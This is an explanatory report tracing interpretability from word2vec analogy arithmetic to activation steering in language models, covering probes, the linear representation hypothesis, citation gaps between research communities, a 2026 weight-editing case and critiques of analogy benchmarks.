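# From word-vector analogies to activation steering: what interpretability carried over and what it rediscovered

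## Word vectors, probes and steering vectors: the basic ideas

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and does arithmetic on them to predict the next word. A persistent idea in the field is that some directions in this vector space have meanings people can name, so that moving a vector in a particular direction makes it represent something more female, for example, or more plural. The idea became famous in 2013, when researchers at Google solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Ten years later, other researchers were adding vectors to the internal computations of large language models to change what the models wrote, a technique called activation steering.

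### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. A program learns these numbers from text by relying on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that you can infer much of a word's meaning from the words that occur near it. *Steering Word Embeddings*, an interactive introduction to the subject, traces this hypothesis to a 1954 paper by Harris. For example, "king" and "queen" both appear near words like "throne" and "crown". They differ mainly in the gendered words around them, and "man" and "woman" differ in much the same way.

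*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two simple learning programs, together called word2vec. Continuous bag of words (CBOW) predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words on either side. Skip-gram takes one word and predicts its neighbours.

Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word in the vocabulary, v for when the word makes the prediction and v′ for when it is the thing to predict. If the current word is w, the probability that skip-gram gives to a neighbour o is

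p(o | w) = exp(v′_o · v_w) / Σ_u exp(v′_u · v_w)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over every word u in the vocabulary. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the average logarithm of this probability across the neighbours that occur in the text. If two words have the same neighbours, their vectors have to give the same predictions, so the vectors end up similar.

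The sum underneath is expensive, since a vocabulary can run to between a hundred thousand and ten million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task, negative sampling. For each real neighbour o the program draws k other words n₁ … n_k at random and learns to tell the real one from the random ones, by raising

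log σ(v′_o · v_w) + Σ_i log σ(−v′_{n_i} · v_w)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two to five random words are enough on a large body of text, five to twenty on a small one. At no point does anyone tell the program what a capital city is, or which words are feminine.

### King minus man plus woman

Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and you get an offset, the step that leads from one word to the other. Add that step to "woman" and you land somewhere near "queen". In general, for a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the method picks

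answer = the word x with the largest cos(x, a* − a + b)

where cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|) measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. With a = man, a* = king and b = woman this is the famous sum.

Mikolov, Corrado and their co-authors credited the king and queen example to a paper that Mikolov had written with Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. They added a test large enough to compare sets of word vectors. It has 8,869 semantic questions of five types (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types (apparent is to apparently as rapid is to rapidly). They listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word matched the expected one exactly, so synonyms were marked wrong. The search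 also excluded the three words in the question. Later critiques, including *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), examined this and other features of the scoring.

The scores that Mikolov and colleagues reported, in per cent of questions answered correctly, were these:

| Vectors | Numbers per word | Words of training text | Semantic | Syntactic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
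| Mikolov's earlier recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 15.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

None of the vectors other groups had published scored above 12.3%. Given the example of copper and its symbol Cu, the 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors returned Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but plutonium for uranium. Given Japan and sushi, they returned bratwurst for Germany and pizza for the USA.

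One pair of words gives a rough estimate of a relationship, because "king" and "man", for example, differ in more ways than rank. Near the end of the paper, the team reports that using the average offset from ten example pairs, instead of a single offset, raised the accuracy of their best models by about ten percentage points.

The paper from October 2013 added a second kind of arithmetic, addition without subtraction. "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River", and "koruna" is among the four words nearest to "Czech" plus "currency". Mikolov and colleagues explained this from the training objective. A word's vector is related logarithmically to the probabilities of its neighbouring words, so adding two vectors corresponds to multiplying two sets of probabilities. The sum behaves like a logical "and" because the product is high only for words that are likely under both.

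### The same parallelogram in 1973

Forty years before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed the same formula in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* as a theory of how people solve analogies. They treated concepts as points in a space. For the problem "A is to B as C is to what?", they placed the ideal answer at C + B − A and predicted that people would tend to choose the option nearest that point. The model is known as the parallelogram model because the four points form a parallelogram.

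Their first illustration placed kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with "son" at (0, 0, 0), "daughter" at (0, 0, 1) and "uncle" at (1, 1, 0). The answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is the word at (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is "aunt".

For their main test, Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space that had not been designed to fit their theory. It came from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different thirty mammals were from each other and had fitted the ratings to three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of thirty problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to" chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep. The animal nearest to the ideal point (here the cow) got 70.9% of the first choices, and the farthest got under 5%. In a later experiment, students learned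 about imaginary animals by analogy alone. A "bof" was a point between the elephant and the camel, and students who had seen it only in analogies described it as large, often camel-sized.

The formula is the same for the word2vec space as for Henley's, but the word2vec space came from raw text instead of human judgments and had hundreds of dimensions instead of three. The answer also had to rank above a whole vocabulary instead of three alternatives.

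### What changes in a transformer

In October 2013, Mikolov and colleagues suggested that non-linear models also tend towards a linear arrangement of words. They pointed out that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also got better at analogies as the training data grew. If so, the straight-line structure in word2vec is not just a by-product of a simple model that does very little computation between its vectors and its predictions.

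Today's large language models are transformers, which are non-linear and many layers deep. A transformer first assigns each token (a word or a piece of a word) a fixed vector, much as word2vec does for words. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, breaks each layer into two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. A small feed-forward network then detects features of the result, and the layer adds the output to the token's vector and passes the sum on.

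An activation is the vector that the network computes for a given token at a given layer. Word2vec has one vector for "bank". A transformer also starts with one vector for the word, but by the middle layers "bank" in "river bank" and "bank" in "savings bank" have different activations, because the word before has changed them. So a researcher who wants the model's vector for a concept has to specify the layer, the token position and the texts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes these choices in its notation, along with the component of the layer that the activation comes from.

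The last step of the 2013 analogy method was to look up the nearest word in a list. An activation in the middle of a transformer has no entry in such a list, because it represents a word in the context of everything before it. Researchers have instead used the directions to read a property from an activation, or to change the activation and see what the model does.

### Probes, differences of means and steering vectors

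A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and answers yes if

w · h + b > 0

Researchers collect activations for texts with known labels (such as statements marked true or false), fit w and b to some of them without changing the network, and measure how often the probe is right on the rest. For a property with several possible values, the probe computes one such score per value and picks the highest.

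A successful linear probe shows that a flat boundary separates activations with the property from those without it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes this from a stronger condition, that changing the property always moves the activation in the same direction. Classes can be separable without meeting that condition. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also distinguish how a representation forms from how it is used. A probe tests the path from the input to the activation. Whether the model uses the information to produce its output depends on the path from the activation onwards, and studying that path requires intervention.

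A **difference of means** needs no fitting at all. Collect activations for examples that have the property and for examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

To find a vector for honesty, for example, researchers can instruct a model to be honest in one set of prompts and to lie in another, average its activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This is very close to the 2013 method of averaging the differences between ten pairs of word vectors. When the examples come in matched pairs, the two methods give identical vectors, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

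A **steering vector** is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its output:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The model processes the prompt as usual up to the chosen layer, where the researcher's code adds αv to the activation. The remaining layers then process the altered activation. The model's weights don't change. Wehner and colleagues credit the initial work on the technique to Turner and colleagues and to Li and colleagues. They describe three ways to get v: computing it from contrasting inputs, as above; searching for the vector that best produces a desired output; or having a second program learn a long list of features from unlabelled activations and taking v from that list.

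A small example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a model gave these four for two polite and two rude messages:

- polite: (4, 3) and (6, 1), with mean (5, 2)
- rude: (2, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (2, 1)

The difference of means is v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). The first polite message minus the first rude one is (2, 1), and the second polite message minus the second rude one is (4, 1). v is the average of these two offsets.

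The same v can serve as a probe. Its dot product with the polite activations is 15 and 19, and with the rude ones 8 and 6. The two group means score 17 and 7, so put the threshold halfway, at 12, and the probe w = (3, 1), b = −12 sorts all four correctly. (A probe that a computer fits to the data will often settle on a somewhat different w.)

Suppose a fifth message has activation (1, 4). It scores 3 + 4 = 7, on the rude side. Steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (1, 4) + (3, 1) = (4, 5), which scores 17, the same as the polite mean. With α = 0.5 it becomes (2.5, 4.5) and scores 12, exactly on the threshold. With α = 2 it becomes (7, 6) and scores 27, well above any of the polite messages used to compute that mean. We can't tell from these scores what the model will write from (4, 5), because the later layers have yet to process it.

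### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding v at strength α should add politeness only if the network stores politeness as a direction like v. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts in general this way. Lee and colleagues found the phrase in a 1976 cognitive science paper about how people picture numbers along a line. Its present use dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions. In Google Scholar searches, Lee's team counted two new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

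Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, revisited the definition in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He began with king − man + woman, which he called part of a cluster of intuitions going back to the word-vector results and earlier. He wrote that the 2022 wording had conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second claim was the one that mattered, and he split it into two parts.

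The first is composition as addition. A feature is present when its vector is part of the sum. Olah's example is a text that gives feedback in an informal style, for which the activation contains the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. The second is intensity as scaling. The size of a feature's vector shows how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is there, so a passage that is probably about Monday but could be about another day gets a shorter Monday vector. Put together, an activation is a weighted sum,

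h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the vector of a feature and each x its intensity. Each part of the hypothesis has a counterpart in the steering formula. Composition as addition is what entitles a researcher to add v to an activation that is already full of other content, and intensity as scaling is what makes α a volume control.

Olah's version allows features with more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This can still count as linear on Olah's account if the angle around the circle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents the intensity. "Midnight on Tuesday" could then fall between Tuesday and Wednesday.

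He offered all this tentatively and doubted that any of the definitions would last. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still finds no consensus on how to state the hypothesis, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes both of Olah's parts to dispute them. The hypothesis also has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

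### Carried over, rediscovered, known but not applied

Both the word2vec papers and current steering experiments subtract one vector from another to isolate a meaning. Researchers working on word vectors learned a good deal about when this subtraction works, when it only appears to, and which checks can tell the difference. The questions for this report are how much of that knowledge reached the people who now apply the method to language models, how much they had to rediscover, and what their results therefore show about the inside of a model. Three labels help to sort the cases.

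A result has **carried over** when later work uses and cites it. The basic idea of 2013 has carried over in this sense. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors, and cites Mikolov's 2013 work as a source.

Later researchers have **rediscovered** a result when they reach it without citing the earlier work. The parallelogram is an example, because neither of the two word2vec papers cites Rumelhart and Abrahamson, although both cite Rumelhart's 1986 paper with Hinton and Williams on training neural networks. The term refers only to what the papers cite, and the word2vec researchers may have known about the 1973 model.

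A limit is **known but not applied** when later researchers cite it, or could easily have known of it, but don't run the check it requires. For example, Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that probing alone cannot establish that a model uses the information a probe finds. The label would apply to a paper that cites them but still concludes from a probe alone that the model uses that information.

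## How the idea travelled: citations, forum posts and two research communities

Researchers who built image generators took up Mikolov's arithmetic within two years. In 2015 Radford, Metz and Chintala presented DCGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, such as a face. They averaged the lists that produced three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces. The network turned the resulting list into a picture of a smiling man. They cited king − man + woman as the example they were following. The arithmetic, they reported, was unstable with a single picture per concept but stable when they averaged three.

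White named the smile vector in 2016. He averaged the vectors of smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces without a smile, so his vector is a difference of means. Adding more of it to a face widened the smile but also made the face less masculine. The women in his celebrity photographs smiled more often than the men, so the vector had picked up some of the difference between women and men. White corrected this by averaging over gender-balanced groups. He did the same for smiling and open mouths, which also tend to occur together, and got two vectors that he could apply separately.

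When a researcher subtracts one group's average from another's, the resulting vector includes whatever differs between the two groups, even differences the researcher didn't have in mind.

In 2018 Kim and colleagues used directions to explain the decisions of image classifiers. Suppose you want to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise a zebra. They collected pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector v. For each picture of a zebra, with activation h, they calculated

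S = ∇score(h) · v

where ∇score(h) lists how fast the network's zebra score rises as each entry of h rises. S is positive if a tiny step along v would raise the score, so it describes what steering would do at a very small α. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues also trained vectors on random pictures in place of the stripes, and threw out any concept whose results looked no different from those. Their method thus had a probe, a small hypothetical intervention and a random control, five years before steering became popular in language models.

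### From optimised vectors to activation addition

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the name "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, already contained what it needed to write any given sentence. For each sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations, then repeatedly adjusted the vector to make the sentence more probable, leaving the model itself unchanged. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, GPT-2 reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. Adding it to the initial word vectors or just before the output worked badly.

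Then they did arithmetic on the results. They found steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, and moved a new sentence from one style to the other with

new z = old z + λ × (mean z of the target style − mean z of the source style)

At a steering strength of λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative ones produced less fluent text. At the same strength, a sentence praising the taste became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and the model wrote that the taste was unpleasant only at λ = 2. On the standard test, the method did about as well as some systems built specifically to change sentiment, but worse than the best ones.

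White used the same formula, and Mikolov used it before him, but Subramani and colleagues cite neither word2vec paper. For the idea of an offset vector, they cite work on autoencoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector and rebuild the sentence from it. They do cite some of the literature on embeddings. GloVe, a rival of word2vec, and two methods for averaging word vectors serve as baselines for measuring how similar two sentences are. They also cite a 2019 paper by Ethayarajh on the geometry of contextual vectors to support the point that a model's first layer holds only low-level information. They don't cite the critics of analogy tests or of gender directions.

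In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues posted a simpler method on a forum for AI safety research. They ran the word "Love" through GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the activations just before layer 6. They did the same for "Hate", subtracted these activations from the first set, multiplied the difference by five, and added the result while the model was processing "I hate you because". The model then wrote "you're a wonderful person". Other pairs of prompts made it write about weddings or conspiracies. Some pairs failed, and after an hour of trying the team had found no vector that made the model write in French.

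Turner and colleagues wrote that they were "not the first to steer language model behavior" by adding vectors, and called Subramani's paper the most closely related work. They claimed a new way of finding the vectors without optimisation, by subtracting activations the model computes anyway. That is a fair description of the difference, since Subramani averaged vectors that each took a separate search to find. The difference mattered in practice because anyone with two prompts could now make a steering vector in seconds.

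Their appendix on related work covers both routes. It describes word2vec, from "the ancient era of ten years ago", reproduces Mikolov's 2013 diagrams of gender and capital-city offsets, and lists many image papers. It also covers parallel work by Merullo and colleagues, who had found a capital-city offset like Mikolov's inside a transformer language model. The vector turned Poland into Warsaw, and when they added it in an unrelated context, it turned China into Beijing.

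The appendix also includes White's warning about smiles and gender, at length. So the people who made steering popular had learned of one known limit of difference vectors from computer vision. But the passage on word embeddings cites only Mikolov and omits the ten years of criticism that followed. Turner's team also did not adopt averaging as a remedy. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts and noted that they hadn't tried combining several, although Mikolov had gained about ten points from averaging offsets and DCGAN had needed three pictures per concept.

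Two more papers followed that year. Li and colleagues used probes to find the parts of a model whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and pushed those activations towards the values typical of true answers. Zou and colleagues gave the approach a general name, representation engineering, and applied it to honesty, power-seeking and other traits. They did cite Mikolov and a well-known 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors.

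Later papers now get more of the credit, as in the survey by Wehner and colleagues. In November 2026, Hewitt suggested Turner's paper as a good citation for the linear representation hypothesis itself, although Turner's team had referred readers back to word2vec.

### Two communities, one subject

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) attribute the gaps in these reference lists to how the field grew. They describe two groups that studied the insides of language models in parallel.

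The older group came from natural language processing (NLP) and had been publishing analyses of neural language models since 2016. It had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020. By then its members had argued repeatedly about probes, attention maps and single neurons, and about whether finding a pattern in a model shows that the model uses it.

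The newer group grew out of computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in Circuits, a series of articles on image classifiers. At the time, people usually explained such a classifier by highlighting the pixels that had most influenced its decision. Olah wanted a name for a different project, which was to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this was new in computer vision. In 2021 the Circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other researchers were already doing much the same work.

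Vision researchers could easily overlook this. Much of the machine learning world still saw language as an application of machine learning. Saphra went through the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL's conferences.

Many of the people who then joined the newer group came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had read arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that understanding the models might help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong, Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. Many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed, so the newer group could mistake their silence there for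 lack of interest.

Newcomers learned the field from guides and tutorials, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular ones often start their account of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022. A reader who began there would miss the critiques of word analogies and most of the debate over probing. Attributions could also be wrong. A widely read guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer group, credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Two other teams had used the method on neural networks in 2020.

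When the newer group began to publish at academic conferences, some researchers in the older one pointed to earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded BlackboxNLP and wrote a survey of probing, welcomed Zou's paper as important but complained that it ignored "a large body of work" that others had published on the subject over the previous five years. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said another result reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper on word vectors by Levy and Goldberg. He thought the ability was probably not new, even if current models had more of it.

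Belinkov's "five years" is useful because it narrows down which work went uncited. Zou's team had cited the famous word-vector papers of 2013 and 2016, and Turner's team had cited Mikolov. But they tended to leave out the less famous work from about 2016 to 2022, in which NLP researchers had worked out what the early results did not show.

This history is based on tutorials, guides and public posts, which show that experts saw reinvention and could name cases. We can't estimate from them how common it was, because people don't post complaints about papers that cite prior work properly. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sort papers into the two groups by the lead author's background and contacts, so a paper whose lead author crossed between the communities could be placed in either group.

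### The charge of renaming

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, made a similar complaint about his own community, saying it had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of existing research. He had co-written a survey of methods for understanding neural networks. Only four of its 21 subsections included a significant amount of work from the safety community, and only one was about circuits. Yet he had often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to read less and start projects sooner.

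Casper's examples vary in strength. One is contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that trains a classifier on a model's activations without labels, using pairs of contradictory statements. Casper said that this was a probe, that unsupervised probes already existed, and that the paper did not engage with the probing literature. He also traced "superposition" and "polysemous", as terms for vectors with several meanings, to a 2016 paper on word embeddings. He argued that the problem these terms describe was largely the one other researchers called entanglement. He conceded that the Circuits authors seemed to know that literature and that their 2022 paper discussed it much more thoroughly.

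Other examples were looser analogies. Casper compared explaining a network's circuits to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match given behaviour. He also described detecting deception in a model as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data. Readers objected to both comparisons. One answered that a trojan detector might miss a deceptive model, because such a model need not behave very differently from an honest one. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the link to program synthesis, and pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that worked on real ones.

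A third reader rejected the premise and held that reframing and reinventing are valuable in themselves. Casper asked for the argument. A decent one is that a new description can suggest experiments that the old one didn't, and two groups that reach the same result independently give more reason to believe it than one group does. Steering is an example of a useful reframing. Subramani's team presented their vectors as a way to control text, which required a separate search for each sentence. Turner's team presented much the same vector addition as a test of how a model represents concepts and dropped the search, which made the method fast enough for others to try on hundreds of concepts.

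Independence between research groups is useful only if each group does its own checks, and researchers who use a method under a new name tend to miss the checks developed under the old one. For example, someone who trains a "probe" and looks up the word will find Belinkov's survey and its list of necessary controls, but someone who runs "contrast-consistent search" may not.

Despite their complaints, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer group with the field's popularity. The group brought students, energy and millions of dollars in research grants from charities concerned with AI risk, and many NLP researchers have since adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. The group also produced new results, such as the discovery of induction heads, which are pairs of components that together let a model continue a repeated sequence. Earlier studies had described such components only one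 at a time.

The newer group also placed some emphasis on causal tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that it supports its readings of attention patterns with interventions more often than earlier work did. Turner's team argued for steering over probing on the same grounds, since adding a vector and watching the output change shows that the direction has an effect, which a probe alone can't show. But NLP researchers were already testing their probes by intervention in 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that much current mechanistic work rarely mentions causality.

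### What a missing citation can prove

Little of this has been measured. Saphra's count of ICML papers shows that machine learning researchers paid little attention to language conferences in 2020, but it covers all of machine learning, not just interpretability. Casper's 21 subsections reflect how he and his co-authors chose to divide the subject. The Google Scholar searches by Lee and colleagues track only the spread of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". Measuring the split between the two communities would require counting how often each one's papers cite the other's, year by year.

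A missing citation is weak evidence that the authors didn't know the earlier work. Subramani and colleagues don't cite Mikolov, but it's hard to believe that three NLP researchers in 2022 hadn't heard of king − man + woman. Some results become so familiar that people stop citing them, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Authors also omit citations for lack of space, or because they learned an idea in conversation.

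A citation also does not prove that the authors took in the earlier work's findings. Turner's appendix quotes White on unbalanced averages, but the experiments use single pairs of prompts, so there are no averages to balance.

A reference list does reliably show which earlier work readers are pointed to. A student who learned steering from the 2022 and 2023 papers and followed their citations on word vectors would have found the successes of 2013 quickly, but the later critiques only with some luck. For judging a particular experiment, whether the researchers ran the check that the older literature calls for is more informative than what they cited.

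### A weight edit that turned out to be steering

A case from November 2026 shows how easily the same operation can go unrecognised, for reasons unrelated to the split between communities. On 2 November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) announced in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, could read and write the weights of neural networks directly. Their main example was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, with no training, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The MIT team predicted that language models that reason about weights would soon replace the usual training algorithms. Press coverage began the same day with Franzen's *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026), and a post by the lead author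 drew nearly ten million views.

Doubts followed within a day. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, the computational linguist Matthew Honnibal (2026) went through the experiments one by one and pointed out that Astra had worked from raw weights alone only on tiny networks of at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it had written Python programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts, much as a human engineer would.

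*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes what those programs did. Astra began by writing four pairs of short texts, each made up of a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went in circles. It ran all eight through Qwen and averaged the activations separately for the looping and productive texts. The difference of these means, scaled to length 1, is a direction u for looping.

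The next step put that direction into the weights. In each layer of a transformer, the feed-forward network ends with a matrix W, which multiplies a list of internal values h to give the output Wh that the layer adds to the activation. Astra adjusted each column w_j of W by subtracting a multiple s of its component along u:

new w_j = w_j − s (u · w_j) u

Write c_j for the number −s (u · w_j), with c_j = 0 for any column left alone. The edited layer then produces

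new output = Wh + (c · h) u

This is the steering formula with u as the fixed vector and c · h in place of α, so the strength varies from token to token. If Astra edits every column, the edit multiplies the layer's output along u by 1 − s. At s = 1 the layer stops pushing towards looping, and at s = 3 it pushes away from looping twice as hard as it originally pushed towards it.

Astra tried several settings in two of the layers, on training problems in mathematics. Barry gives the accuracies:

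| Edit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, s = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, s = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, s = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, s = 6 | 55% |

The last row is the edit that Astra kept. Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Barry replaced that longer search with a standard optimisation method that takes a few minutes, changed an eighth as many weights, and got about the same score on MATH-500. He also tried a direction from Qwen's own looping and productive passages, sorted by a simple repetition detector, and it scored within about four points of Astra's.

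On 17 November, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is equivalent to a special case of activation steering in which the strength depends linearly on the current activation. They compared Astra to a clever researcher who combines known steering techniques with synthetic data, and they found that short invented texts gave a more effective direction than the more obvious choice, Qwen's real output. Recognising the method also allowed them to improve it by training the part that sets the steering strength. Eight months earlier, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) had already presented changes to a model's weights as shifts in its activations.

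A separate experiment arrived at the plainer kind of steering, which adds a fixed vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained a small number of Qwen's weights for a few minutes on the model's own correct answers. The changes were concentrated in channels that hardly vary from one input to the next, so they acted like a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as editing the weights this way.

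The gain should also be measured against a different baseline. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen scored between 44% and 52% in a re-run with its long reasoning mode off, its default setting. The edit removed an obstacle to abilities Qwen already had. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

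It's hard to say whether steering was carried over or rediscovered here. Astra's training data presumably included many descriptions of it, and Astra ran the random-direction control that a careful steering paper would include. But models don't list their sources when they write programs. Others could identify the method because the MIT team had released the complete logs of every experiment, as Maier (2026) stressed in *Weight-Space Programming*.

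## What word-analogy scores measured

Astra also tried a random direction on Qwen, so readers could see how much of the gain almost any direction would bring. The 2013 analogy test had no such control. A set of word vectors scored a point by producing the one right word from the whole vocabulary. Guessing almost never does that, so a score of 60% looked like strong evidence that a relation such as "capital of" is a consistent offset between vectors.

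Blind guessing is a poor comparison, though, because a method that ignores offsets could still get many plurals right. "Cow" and "cows" appear near similar words in text, so their vectors are close together whatever the offsets between singulars and plurals look like.

### Scores without the offset

Tal Linzen measured how many in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. He took skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages, and put Mikolov's questions to them in several ways. For "a is to a* as b is to what?", these were the main ones:

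| Method | Finds the word nearest to | Can answer a, a* or b? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal formula | b + (a* − a) | yes |
| Standard test | b + (a* − a) | no |
| Ignore a | b + a* | no |
| Only b | b | no |
| Opposite direction | b − (a* − a) | no |

With the literal formula, the nearest word was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so the arithmetic almost never produced a new word. The method works only because the standard test excludes the three question words as answers.

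With that rule in place, the vectors scored 0.60 overall. Taking the nearest neighbour of b, with no offset, uses no information about the relation, but it still scored about 0.24, two fifths of the standard score. On plurals, this nearest-neighbour method scored 0.70, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset gave the right plural 45% of the time.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose word vectors had two numbers, and the question is "cow is to cows as apple is to what?" Let cow = (3, 7), cows = (3, 6), apple = (8, 2) and apples = (8, 3). The offset from "cow" to "cows" is (0, −1), and the offset from "apple" to "apples" is (0, 1). They point in exactly opposite directions, so these vectors have no consistent plural offset. The formula gives (8, 2) + (0, −1) = (8, 1), and the cosines with that point are:

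| Word | Vector | Cosine with (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (8, 2) | 0.99 |
| apples | (8, 3) | 0.97 |
| tree | (6, 5) | 0.84 |
| cows | (3, 6) | 0.55 |
| cow | (3, 7) | 0.50 |
| river | (1, 9) | 0.23 |

The literal answer is "apple". The standard test rules that out, moves on to "apples" and awards a point.

Linzen's second check reversed the questions. If a relation is a consistent offset, going from states to cities instead of from cities to states only flips the offset's sign, so the score should stay the same. It fell by 0.11 on average. For US cities it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, which Linzen attributed to many cities sharing one state, so their offsets can't all be equal. But the score for common capitals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53, even though each country has one capital. Across categories, the changes had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the "only b" baseline, so much of the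 difference came from how crowded the space is around each kind of word.

The baselines also changed which vectors looked best. Of the three sets he compared, the vectors trained on only two neighbouring words to each side had the lowest score on the usual measure, 0.53. But they had the largest lead over "only b", 0.42, and so the best evidence for consistent offsets.

A person solving analogies would also avoid repeating a word from the question, as Linzen acknowledged. The rule is therefore reasonable for a program built to answer analogies, but it's a problem when the score is meant to measure the geometry of the space.

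### Three similarities in one sum

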